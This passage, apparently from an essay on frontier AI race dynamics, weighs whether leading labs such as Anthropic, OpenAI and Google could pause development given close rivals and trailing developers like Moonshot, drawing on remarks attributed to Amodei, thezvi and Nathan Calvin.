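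When leaders name rivals, they mostly name each other. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" blamed intense competitive pressure on every company and country. In November Amodei called six weeks a significant delay because the American leaders are so close together. A two-week pause would erase a two-week lead over OpenAI but less than a tenth of a six-month lead over Moonshot.

Chinese followers matter more when the proposal is a long pause. thezvi quotes Amodei calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is a version of the argument from competition with China. thezvi, who favors slowing down more than Amodei does, answers that the American lead is large enough to manage the risk. Amodei also expects great benefits from AI and believes that developers can build it safely, so removing the followers would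 not by itself persuade him to accept an indefinite pause.

Anthropic's position on whether a company can promote safety from second place is unclear. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who attributes to it the remark "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House Accord. But thezvi also reports that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place. If the remark were literally true, any rival that might overtake Anthropic would be a reason to end a pause, but if Amodei's admission is right, losing first place is a disadvantage that a company might accept.

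The distinction between near rivals and followers would matter less if the leaders made an agreement. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all built highly capable models, contained the risks well and stopped together, their safety would, on the race model, depend on their lead over the best developer outside the agreement. On Raschka's general index, that developer was Moonshot in early December, about three months behind. If three months is "soon" and Moonshot could not make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions would no longer bind it, however well OpenAI and Google behaved.
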